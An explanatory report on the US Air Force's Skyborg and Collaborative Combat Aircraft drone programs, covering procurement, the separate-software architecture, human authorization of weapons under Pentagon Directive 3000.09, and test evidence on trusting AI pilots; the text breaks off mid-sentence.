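# Skyborg and Collaborative Combat Aircraft: the US Air Force's test of AI wingmen

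## What were Skyborg and Collaborative Combat Aircraft meant to do, and what has been built?

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet-powered uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is buying to fight alongside its crewed fighters. A CCA flies itself but takes orders from a person, who in most plans is the pilot of a nearby fighter. The program that buys them is also called CCA. Much of the groundwork came from Skyborg, a research program started in 2019 to build software that could fly cheap jet drones beside crewed fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two CCA designs into production, one from General Atomics, which makes the Reaper drone, and one from Anduril, a younger, venture-backed defense firm. It has not yet made its final choice of the software that will carry out their missions.

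The Air Force wants these aircraft because it is short of fighters. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston give the figures in *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a 2024 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. By 2022 the Air Force fleet was less than half its 1990 size, roughly 80 percent of the fighters had outlasted their planned service lives, and the average fighter was about 30 years old. Those numbers come from the Mitchell Institute, which belongs to an association that advocates for the Air Force. An F-35, the main fighter now in production, arrives two to three years after it is ordered, and its suppliers can support about 150 aircraft a year, so the Air Force could not quickly replace heavy losses in a war with China.

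An uncrewed aircraft needs no life support, cockpit displays or ejection seat, which should make it cheaper and quicker to build. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists air-to-air and air-to-ground combat, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance as the jobs the Air Force has in mind. Large numbers could also confuse enemy aircraft and overwhelm air defenses. Such an aircraft is called a loyal wingman, meaning that it accompanies a crewed aircraft and takes orders from its pilot. It is attritable if it is reusable but cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it. Manned–unmanned teaming is the wider practice of using crewed and uncrewed aircraft on one mission, with people directing the uncrewed ones.

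The Air Force divides the software that flies the aircraft into two parts. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft stable, within its limits and on its commanded path. Mission autonomy turns an order such as "patrol here" into tactics and maneuvers. Most of what the Air Force has tried to do differently with CCA depends on keeping the two separate.

### Skyborg

Skyborg grew out of an earlier program at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Low-Cost Attritable Aircraft Technology, which worked on materials, engines, sensors and control software for cheap drones. One branch of that program produced the XQ-58 Valkyrie, a jet drone made by Kratos. The Valkyrie work then moved to Skyborg, where the laboratory wanted more live flying and experiments, according to the CSIS paper.

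In 2019 the Air Force made Skyborg one of its first three Vanguards, a label for research that its leaders commit to turning into working equipment. AFRL's *Skyborg* describes a single team of laboratory staff and acquisition officials, so the eventual buyer was involved in the research early on. In July 2020, Boeing, General Atomics, Kratos and Northrop Grumman won the right to compete for up to $400 million of orders, AFRL announced. That December, Kratos received $37.7 million for prototypes, Boeing $25.7 million and General Atomics $14.3 million, according to the defense news site C4ISRNET.

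These prototypes were to carry the Autonomy Core System, a package of hardware and software that did the pilot's work and that engineers could move from one type of drone to another. AFRL (2021) expected the system to detect threats in the air and on the ground, work out how near they were and identify ways to strike or evade them, within rules of engagement that human teammates set. It would give pilots information to act on and would not replace them.

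The first flight tested far less than that. On 29 April 2021, the system flew a Kratos UTAP-22 Mako, a small jet derived from a target drone, for 130 minutes at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Skyborg Makes First Flight Aboard Kratos Mako*, the aircraft responded to navigation commands and stayed inside its geo-fences, which are electronic boundaries on a map. It also stayed within its flight envelope, the speeds, heights and loads it can safely handle, and performed some coordinated maneuvers. People monitored it from the ground and the air.

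Nearly all of this is flight autonomy. The Air Force left teaming with a crewed aircraft for later tests, and the published accounts mention neither a simulated enemy nor a weapon. A Mako takes off with a rocket's help and comes down by parachute, so the software did not have to handle runway takeoffs or landings. The caption to the U.S. Air Force's *Skyborg ACS First Flight* calls the flight the first demonstration of an active autonomy capability on an Air Force test range, which suggests how early the work was.

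In October 2021 two General Atomics MQ-20 Avengers flew together under the same autonomy system and exchanged data to coordinate their flight. Brig. Gen. Dale White, who then ran fighter acquisition, considered portability the most important result. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Wildly Successful’ Skyborg Will Become Program of Record* that one core system had flown two quite different aircraft from two different vendors. This showed that autonomy software could move between airframes, but not how well it would perform in combat.

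When White spoke in August 2022, the Air Force was already planning the handover to CCA. Its budget request for fiscal 2023 included more than $100 million over two years to mature Skyborg's technology, and AFRL's *Autonomous Attritable Aircraft Experiment (AAAx)* (2022) credits the test flights with helping to shape the transition. In November 2022 Kristen Baldwin, the Air Force's deputy assistant secretary for science and technology, said that Skyborg was "closing down" and would move into a CCA program in 2023, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. She expected one more software demonstration that year. According to DefenseScoop's *AFRL’s Skyborg program gearing up for final software demonstration*, she said all of the technology would transfer, including the architecture for developing the software.

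CCA seems to have inherited mainly the idea behind Skyborg's architecture, that autonomy should be portable and that the government should own the standard that makes it portable. AFRL had promised such a "Government reference architecture" when it announced the first Skyborg contracts in 2020. Neither of the CCA designs now in production is a Skyborg prototype. General Atomics based its bid on the XQ-67A, which came out of a separate AFRL project. Anduril's jet began as the Fury, designed by Blue Force Technologies, a small company that had been one of Skyborg's secondary vendors and that Anduril bought in 2023. The CCA prototypes have flown with companies' own mission software.

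### From five designs to two production lines

In January 2024 five companies had contracts to design a CCA: Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. On 24 April the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to continue with the first generation, called Increment 1. It funded both to finish their designs and to build and fly test aircraft close to the production standard. The other three companies could still bid for the production contract but would have to pay for their own development.

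General Atomics' YFQ-42A prototype first flew on 27 August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. On 17 June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, both firms won contracts for final engineering and production, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The aircraft then dropped the "Y" that marks a prototype, and since September they have been called the FQ-42A Vengeance and the FQ-44A Fury.

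In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the buying of fighters, said the Air Force had gone back to all five original bidders before it chose. The contracts cover the first three production lots. Helfrich did not say how the two firms would share them, only that orders would depend partly on how fast and in what numbers each could deliver. He also said the crash of a YFQ-42A in April 2026 had played no part in the decision. The competition was formally open to all five bidders, but the two winners had just had two years of government-funded development, and it is hard to see how a company without a comparable aircraft in flight test could have caught up.

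Officials have given several figures for the size of the fleet. The largest, about 1,000, dates from 2023 and was based on two CCAs for each of roughly 500 advanced crewed fighters. It remains the eventual goal and includes aircraft of various types. The nearer-term targets have changed. In 2024 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, spoke of more than 100 aircraft delivered or on order by September 2029. By March 2026 the service was reconsidering that number, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*. The June contracts came with a new target of over 150 by the end of the decade. On 14 September Kendall's successor, Troy Meink, said that the Air Force intended to have at least 500 in service by 2032, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Trevithick (2026),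 in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, called this an increase from very recent plans.

The three current figures are compatible, but they require the fleet to grow quickly. If it has about 150 aircraft when the decade ends, the factories will have two or three years to add 350 more. They would have to build about 115 to 175 a year, which is roughly what the whole F-35 supply chain can manage. The June figure is a minimum, and early deliveries may exceed it. Both companies had aircraft coming off their production lines by September 2026.

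Some of the 1,000 will come from Increment 2, the second generation, which the Air Force is buying through a separate competition. More than 20 companies can take part, including those that lost in the first round and perhaps some foreign ones, and the aircraft may be designed for quite different priorities from the first pair. Northrop Grumman lost the first competition, but the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* page lists the company's YFQ-48A as the third CCA prototype to receive an official designation.

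### Software sold separately

A fighter's manufacturer normally supplies its software and controls later changes. For CCA, the Air Force buys the airframe and the mission autonomy under separate contracts, an approach it calls "software sold separately." The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned interface standard, makes this workable by letting one firm's mission autonomy run on another firm's aircraft.

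The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) describes how the work is divided. The aircraft maker builds the flight autonomy, a software vendor builds the mission autonomy, and both must comply with A-GRA at the interface between them. When an operator orders a CCA to take off, the mission autonomy determines what the aircraft should do and sends commands across the interface to the flight autonomy, which carries them out safely on that particular airframe. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Helfrich described the flight autonomy as the part tied to safety-critical software, "just the basic things." Without a common interface, each vendor would have to tailor its product to each aircraft.

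Allen and Goldston think the greatest benefit is in certification. Before an aircraft may fly with new software, officials must establish that it is still airworthy, and this takes so much time and work that governments and companies tend to freeze the software once it is approved. Under A-GRA, the government can certify the flight software once, leave it largely alone, and confine changes to bounded modules that either cannot affect the certification or are checked separately. Updates should then come much faster. But a new mission module may change how the aircraft behaves in a fight without affecting its airworthiness, so tactical testing is still needed each time.

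The same CSIS paper warns that a standard meant to fix how parts connect can end up fixing what the parts must be, and that officials who over-specify it would shut out the inventive designs they hoped to attract. One safeguard is that a consortium of more than 30 companies helped develop A-GRA, which makes it less likely to reflect the habits of a single organization. Another is that the Air Force published the standard in July 2026 for any developer to examine, as described in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*.

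Caitlin Lee, who worked on autonomous aircraft at the Mitchell Institute, made a more basic objection to separating the software from the aircraft. She argued in 2022 that the Air Force could not develop AI in isolation and had to keep optimizing it for the platform that carried it. Commercial experience gives her argument some support. Allen and Goldston concede that Apple, SpaceX and the Chinese drone maker DJI all design hardware and software together, but they still prefer separation because a buyer who must take both from one firm may have to accept poor software to get a good aircraft.

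The evidence that A-GRA works is encouraging but still thin. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (Taylor, 2025) cites an Air Force colonel who said engineers in the laboratory had cut the time needed to swap an operator's interface from four months to under five hours. Flights followed in February 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026) disclosed that Collins Aerospace's software was paired with the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's with the YFQ-44A. Collins's product, Sidekick, flew first. According to General Atomics, an operator on the ground switched it on and sent it mission commands, which the aircraft carried out for more than four hours (The Aviationist, *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs*, 2026).

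The Anduril jet's flight on 24 February was more telling because it used two mission systems. After the jet took off and flew to a set point, Shield AI's Hivemind took over and ran a series of test tasks. Then, without landing, the aircraft switched to Anduril's Lattice software and repeated them, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reported. This showed that two mission systems can work on one CCA, but it did not test the other half of the promise, that one mission system can work on both CCAs. Shield AI had flown the General Atomics jet only in simulation, although Hivemind had flown that company's older MQ-20.

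Along with the aircraft orders of June 2026, the Air Force set up a pool of six mission-software vendors under a six-year contract: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI won funding for a six-month development phase. Officials will then judge their progress and keep one or two for another six months, and they plan to name a primary supplier for Increment 1 by summer 2027. Anduril's selection suggests the competition was open, since in February the Air Force had not been considering its Lattice software for Increment 1.

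The Air Force will pay the winner the full license fee only if the software provides a combat capability that matches its operators' needs and feedback, but the announcement gives no formula for using that feedback to set the payment. The Air Force can also order licenses from any of the six at any point in the contract, so the winner will not have a monopoly.

The Air Force has therefore ordered the airframes before choosing the mission software. In February it still planned to make production decisions on both in 2026. The delay gives the software firms another year to compete, and the aircraft can keep flying with any of the candidates in the meantime. It also means that any faults in the interface may be discovered after the service has committed to the jets. The summer 2027 decision will put some strain on the arrangement whichever firm wins, because a single primary supplier will have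 to serve both aircraft. If Anduril wins, General Atomics will be building jets that fly their missions on its direct competitor's software.

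## How does a person direct an aircraft that flies itself, and who decides to fire?

Whichever company supplies the mission software, the operator gives a CCA a task, such as flying to a point, holding a patrol or attacking a particular aircraft, instead of steering it with a stick and throttle. The software works out how to do the task. Operators have tried directing aircraft this way from a fighter cockpit, from the ground and, in Australia, from a radar aircraft.

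### Orders from a cockpit or a laptop

In October 2025 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics drone that had earlier flown in Skyborg, through a mock combat mission over the Nevada Test and Training Range. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*, the pilot sent orders from a tablet, and L3Harris provided the radios and data link. Lockheed Martin (2025), which makes the F-22, stressed that the fighter has a single seat, so its pilot has no second crew member to look after the drone. The companies paid for the demonstration themselves.

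A second test with the same two types of aircraft followed at Edwards Air Force Base in California in early 2026. According to Army Recognition, the tasks were flying to waypoints, holding a combat air patrol (guarding an assigned area against intruders) and going through the steps for engaging an airborne threat.

Crewed fighters began flying beside the CCAs themselves in the summer of 2026, at first without giving them orders. D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A in early October. The drone's software responded with what the Air Force called dynamic maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. This description is so general that it is hard to judge how difficult the tasks were or how much of the pilot's attention they took. The Air Force will pair CCAs only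 with the F-22 at first and is considering the F-35A, the F-16 and two versions of the F-15 for later.

The operator can direct the aircraft from the ground. In April 2026 the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how the Air Force would use CCA, conducted a series of YFQ-44A flights at Edwards. Its operators used an Anduril laptop system to load mission plans, start the automated taxi and takeoff, and give the jet new tasks in flight, according to the news aggregator Particle News. They were members of an operational unit, not engineers or test pilots, which suggests the basic commands are not hard to learn.

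No one yet knows how many CCAs one pilot can direct. The fleet plan assumes two per fighter, but each of the F-22 tests paired one pilot with one drone. CODE, an earlier program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), developed software to let one operator supervise several uncrewed aircraft in defended airspace, but a pilot who is also flying a fighter has less attention to spare. The House Armed Services Committee has asked for a briefing on the interfaces that CCA operators will use, according to the Congressional Research Service. The number will depend partly on how broad an order a pilot may give, which Pentagon policy limits when the order involves weapons.

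### One engagement, step by step

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a single target or a "specific target group," such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft.

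Suppose that a pilot with one CCA meets four enemy fighters. The engagement would run roughly like this:

1. **Detect.** A sensor on the CCA or another aircraft picks up the four fighters, and software maintains a track of each one's position and course.
2. **Identify.** Software may work out what the aircraft are and bring them to the pilot's attention.
3. **Select.** The pilot chooses which of them to attack. A person must do this if the weapon is to count as semi-autonomous.
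4. **Authorize.** The pilot approves the shot.
5. **Launch.** The CCA moves into position and releases the missile.
6. **Guide.** The missile steers itself to the target, using its own radar at the end.

Under the directive, software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify targets, rank the ones a person has selected and time the shot. The Air Force promised something stricter for CCA in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, where it stated that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator." But in the same release, Gen. Dale White said that a CCA could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters." The two statements are consistent if a person approves the shot and the aircraft handles the steps that follow, which is how UK Defence Journal understands them. They would conflict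 if the "parameters" ever let the aircraft choose the target.

Whether a CCA remains semi-autonomous therefore depends on how the pilot words the order. "Attack those four aircraft" keeps it semi-autonomous, but "Attack any fighter of that type that enters this area" does not, because under the directive a type or general class of target is not a specific group. A pilot with two CCAs can probably point out each target, but a pilot with six would be tempted to give broader orders, which could turn a CCA into an autonomous weapon system.

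### The missile shots

The YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert in July 2026. The Air Force announced the shot on 15 July, and the caption to its *Test phase* (2026) dates the flight to 10 July. The aircraft had flown with inert missiles earlier to check its handling, and engineers had then tested in simulation whether it carried out an operator's weapon commands correctly.

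Anduril described the sequence in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*. In ASDNews' *Boeing, RAAF Achieve CCA Missile Fire from MQ-28 Ghost Bat*, Boeing gave a comparable account of an Australian test in December 2025, in which its MQ-28 Ghost Bat fired the same type of missile.

| Step | YFQ-44A, July 2026 | MQ-28, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and identify | Anduril's Lattice software received a track of a simulated target | A crewed F/A-18F fighter identified and tracked a real target drone, then shared the data |
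| Select and authorize | An operator ordered the aircraft to engage the target | An operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft authorized the attack |
| Launch | The aircraft fired as instructed | The aircraft adjusted its position and fired |
| Guide | The missile tracked the simulated target | The missile destroyed the target drone |

A human gave the order in the American test, but neither the Air Force's announcement nor Anduril's statement identifies that person or gives their location. The operator was most likely on the ground, because fighter pilots did not start commanding CCAs in flight until October, though White's reference to a pilot might suggest a cockpit.

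Reports also disagree about whether the missile was live. Breaking Defense called it a live munition. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) pointed to colored bands in the official photograph, yellow for an explosive warhead and brown for fuel. But an Air Force spokesperson said the missile was inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*. The term "live fire" adds to the confusion because it can simply mean that a real missile left the aircraft under its own power. Most likely, this missile had a working motor but no explosive warhead, which would have made little difference to a test with only a simulated target. The spokesperson's statement is explicit, and the photograph was too poor to show which version of the missile it was, though the yellow band remains unexplained.

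The Australian shot was the more complete test, since it had a real target and the missile destroyed it. It was semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definitions, because a crewed fighter identified the target and a person on another aircraft approved the attack, though Boeing called it an "autonomous weapon engagement." The MQ-28 flew, positioned itself and fired on its own. Turkey's Kizilelma, a similar drone, had fired a Turkish missile at a real target shortly before, according to Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*.

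General Atomics' jet has also fired a missile during an Air Force test, according to *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2 December 2026). The Anduril aircraft carries its missiles under its wings. Launching from inside the fuselage is harder, because the doors must open and the missile must drop clear, but it does not change who decides to fire.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

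Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not define "appropriate." CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop," contrary to what many people believe. The directive does set some conditions that officials can check. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off, and the weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended.

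An autonomous weapon system normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They examine the design, the test plans or results, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and the legal review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this process, and CCA would be semi-autonomous as the Air Force describes it. Allen and Goldston noted in 2024 that the government had not said whether CCA would go through the review.

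These rules may be about to change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Tan wrote in July, so the deadline passed no later than the end of October. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

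### Could a software update make CCA an autonomous weapon?

Allen and Goldston argue in their CSIS paper that turning CCA into an autonomous weapon system could be a fairly minor software update for the engineers but a major bureaucratic and political undertaking. They note that the senior review needs the signatures of three of the six most powerful people in the department.

They are right about the engineering in a narrow sense. By the time a person approves a shot, software may already have found, tracked and identified the target. Removing the approval step would take little code, and A-GRA should let the change reach the whole fleet quickly. But the software would then have to identify the target correctly without a person to catch its mistakes. The directive calls for realistic testing against opponents who adapt, which would take far longer than writing the update.

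The directive requires senior review when someone modifies an existing weapon to make it autonomous, and when a weapon has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. The Air Force would therefore need the review even if it planned to use a weapon's autonomous mode only rarely.

Some exemptions from senior review look relevant to CCA, though. An autonomous weapon may defend crewed aircraft against sudden or massed attacks as long as an operator can step in to stop it and its targets are "materiel," meaning equipment. A similar exemption covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles. A CCA that shot down missiles aimed at its pilot's fighter, or at itself, would seem to qualify. It is less clear whether an enemy fighter with a pilot aboard counts as materiel, a term the directive leaves to a separate Pentagon dictionary to define. The policy change may therefore be smaller for defensive tasks than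 Allen and Goldston suggest.

The review's force also depends on the people who run it. Lawfare reports that some Pentagon leaders treated the 2012 version as a de facto barrier to autonomous weapons. Experts told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the revision made a vague process clear enough for officials to follow, without adding major new limits. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

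The current leadership is keen on autonomy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and a memo two months later set deadlines for firming up the plan, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The large bureaucratic step that Allen and Goldston describe is still formally required, but these officials might complete it quickly.

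### When the radio link fails

An operator can approve a shot only if the order reaches the aircraft, and an enemy will try to jam the link. Under the US Department of Defense (2012) version of the directive, an uncrewed aircraft with semi-autonomous weapons that lost communications could attack only targets an operator had already chosen. The 2023 version omits this explicit rule, but the practical effect is similar, because a drone that started choosing its own targets when the link failed would have an autonomous mode and would normally need senior review.

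If the link fails in the example of the four enemy fighters before the pilot has selected a target, the CCA can keep flying, watching and evading, but it cannot attack without acting as an autonomous weapon. If the pilot has already ordered it to attack one of the four, the directive seems to allow the attack, because a person selected the target and software may time the shot. An attack without a link is harder to reconcile with the Air Force's promise that a human operator keeps command of the aircraft "at all times," because nobody can command it without a working link.

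If the Air Force keeps to that promise, an enemy who breaks the link also disarms the CCA until it reconnects. The CCA would still be somewhat useful as a decoy, or as a sensor whose data the pilot gets later. Keeping the CCA closer to the crewed fighter should help, since a shorter link is generally harder to jam, but it also brings the pilot closer to the danger the CCA was supposed to face instead.

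### Should software ever make the decision?

Jamming is the best practical argument for giving the software more freedom. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive argues in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine shows the need for AI-enabled weapons, because electronic warfare can cut remotely piloted ones off from their operators. The Congressional Research Service also suggests that future CCAs may respond to changes in a battle faster and more effectively than human operators. If so, an air force that waits for human approval could lose to one that does not.

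But this argument supports some kinds of autonomy better than others. A CCA that loses its link needs to fly itself, and there is a good case for letting it finish an attack a person has already ordered. The case for letting it pick new targets is weaker. Speed matters most in defending against incoming missiles, and the directive already allows for that. The defenders' best answer is that air battles move quickly, so a target a pilot chose before the jamming began may be gone by the time the CCA is ready to fire.

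Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. It wants governments to require "meaningful human control" and considers "appropriate levels" of judgment too vague. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and for strict limits on the rest. Both concerns apply even when a person approves each shot, because an operator looking at a track on a laptop knows mostly what the software has supplied. If the software has mistaken an airliner for a bomber, an operator who approves the shot quickly may not catch the error.

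Supporters can reply that fighter pilots have long fired at targets they could see only on radar. Allen and Goldston compare weapons whose targets a human selects to the heat-seeking missiles the Pentagon has used for nearly 70 years. Some military lawyers go further and argue that the law requires a proper analysis before an attack but does not require a human to perform it. Air combat is also an easier case than fighting in a city, because fewer civilians are usually nearby. These arguments leave open who should answer for a mistake. The directive makes the people who authorize and operate a weapon responsible for using it with care and within the law. That is reasonable when a pilot has chosen the target, but much less so when the pilot gave a broad order and the software selected the wrong target half an hour later.

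For CCA today, the critics' most persuasive complaint is about secrecy. In every published account, a person approves the shot, but that practice depends on a policy that officials can rewrite or waive and a promise that outsiders cannot check. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not discuss individual systems. The Air Force could address part of the complaint by disclosing, for each test shot, where the operator was and what information the operator had before approving it.

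## What evidence is there that the software can be trusted?

Before a pilot can sensibly send a CCA into a fight, its software has to be reliable, meaning that it does its job nearly every time in the conditions it will meet. The pilot also needs calibrated trust, which means relying on the machine no more and no less than its reliability warrants. The public evidence on both points comes mostly from crewed test aircraft, with much less from CCA.

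*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Glenn Taylor, 2022) presents a way to tell when a pilot trusts software too much or too little. It compares the software's chance of succeeding at a task, the pilot's chance of succeeding by hand, and the pilot's estimate of the software's chance. A wrong estimate matters only if it leads the pilot to make the wrong choice about who does the task. Suppose the pilot would succeed 80 percent of the time and the software 60 percent. A pilot who believes the software's figure is 90 percent will hand over a task that he or she was more likely to complete, which is over-trust. Under-trust is when the pilot keeps a task that the software was more likely to complete.

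The comparison is harder for a CCA because the pilot cannot take over the drone's controls. The alternatives are to send a crewed aircraft or not do the job.

### Dogfights in simulation

Most of what outsiders know about AI in air combat comes from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA program to automate air-to-air fighting and build pilots' trust in the automation. It began with dogfights, which are fought within visual range. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that pilots must master dogfighting maneuvers before they move on to harder missions.

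In the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, eight companies entered software that flew a simulated F-16. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other seven and then beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The pilot had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had recently finished the Air Force's weapons instructor course. He lasted longer each round but never hit his opponent, Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reported.

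The conditions favored the software. It received perfect information about both aircraft, which Aviation Today (2020) noted never happens in a real fight, and the only weapons were guns. The software kept to the F-16's physical limits but did not follow the training rules that shape a pilot's habits, such as the one against passing within 500 feet of another aircraft. The trials showed that software could outfly a good pilot when it had exact information about both aircraft, but they left out much of the difficulty of air combat.

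Heron's work is directly relevant to CCA because Shield AI, one of the companies competing to supply the mission software, bought Heron in 2021. In TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, said that the company's AI fighter pilot won 99.9 percent of engagements. Nobody can tell from that figure how well the AI would do in combat without knowing which opponents it faced and under what rules.

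### Dogfights in the air

ACE then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team flew it 21 times under the control of machine-learning software, which learns its behavior from data or practice instead of following hand-written rules. In September 2023 it flew against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive maneuvers and working up to nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

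The software also obeyed the training rules this time. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that Col. James Valpiani, who then commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, said trust in ACE meant that the software followed those rules while achieving the aim of the exercise. Officials refused to disclose how often the AI won, citing national security, and acknowledged that gaps remained between simulation and flight. Outsiders therefore have good evidence that the software flew safely near another jet but almost none about how well it fought. The team also rewrote the software nearly every day, changing more than 100,000 lines in all, so the 21 flights tested a series of versions.

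Valpiani also said in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* that there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. This is partly because engineers often cannot follow the software's reasoning. The X-62A team added "safety trips" around the AI, code that kept the aircraft within its permitted flight envelope and away from collisions. CCA's flight autonomy appears to serve a similar purpose.

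*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticized the X-62A work for lacking real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air-to-air combat. The Air Force has since addressed the sensor gap. In April 2026 the X-62A completed 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor that tracked a T-38 jet, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). Separate tests checked safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their operators choose. The published account of the intercepts mentions no jamming or attempt by the T-38 to escape.

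The Air Force is also converting six ordinary F-16s into AI test aircraft under a program called VENOM. The first arrived for conversion in April 2024. Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that check flights began in June 2026 and that an AI agent flew one of the jets about a month later, with a pilot monitoring it from the cockpit. According to DARPA (2026), a switch lets the pilot change between human and AI control, and the conversion does not change the jet's core software. Several such aircraft should produce flight data much faster than the single X-62A could.

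DARPA plans to use them for fights among several aircraft beyond visual range, where pilots depend on sensors and long-range missiles. That is closer to a CCA's likely work, since the missile both models have fired is medium-range. AI systems now fly mock dogfights routinely, and long-range combat is the next step, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026). CCA will probably need skill in long-range combat more than in dogfighting, which engineers have tested most. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general running the DARPA program, conceded in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it.

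### Measuring what pilots trust

ACE's researchers wanted to measure trust by watching what pilots did. A pilot who trusts the autopilot should look at it less often and give more attention to other work, while one who doesn't will keep checking it or take back control. Dan Javorsek, who had managed ACE during the AlphaDogfight Trials, described a test setup in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022). A helmet-mounted device tracked the pilot's eyes while the pilot directed a wider mission and the aircraft fought a partly automated dogfight.

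In one experiment, nine pilots flew nine live scenarios while researchers recorded their eye movements, their mental workload and how often they switched the autonomy off. These measures were consistent with the pilots' own reports of trust. But the researchers could not yet tell whether a given pilot trusted the system too much, too little or about the right amount.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), a later study partly funded by ACE, tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention. Pilots flew real combat maneuvers while the researchers simulated an autonomous agent in control. With the system on, the pilots trusted the autonomy more, performed better on their other tasks and had a lower mental workload. The better performance is encouraging, but the rise in trust is good only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little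 before.

The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested 17 military aviators in a multitasking simulation and found that their stated trust in the automation did not reliably predict how they used it. Asking pilots how much they trust a machine is therefore not enough to tell how they will use it.

Cockpit displays might help. Taylor, whose company SoarTech had competed in the AlphaDogfight Trials, described three cues that pilots tried in a virtual-reality headset:

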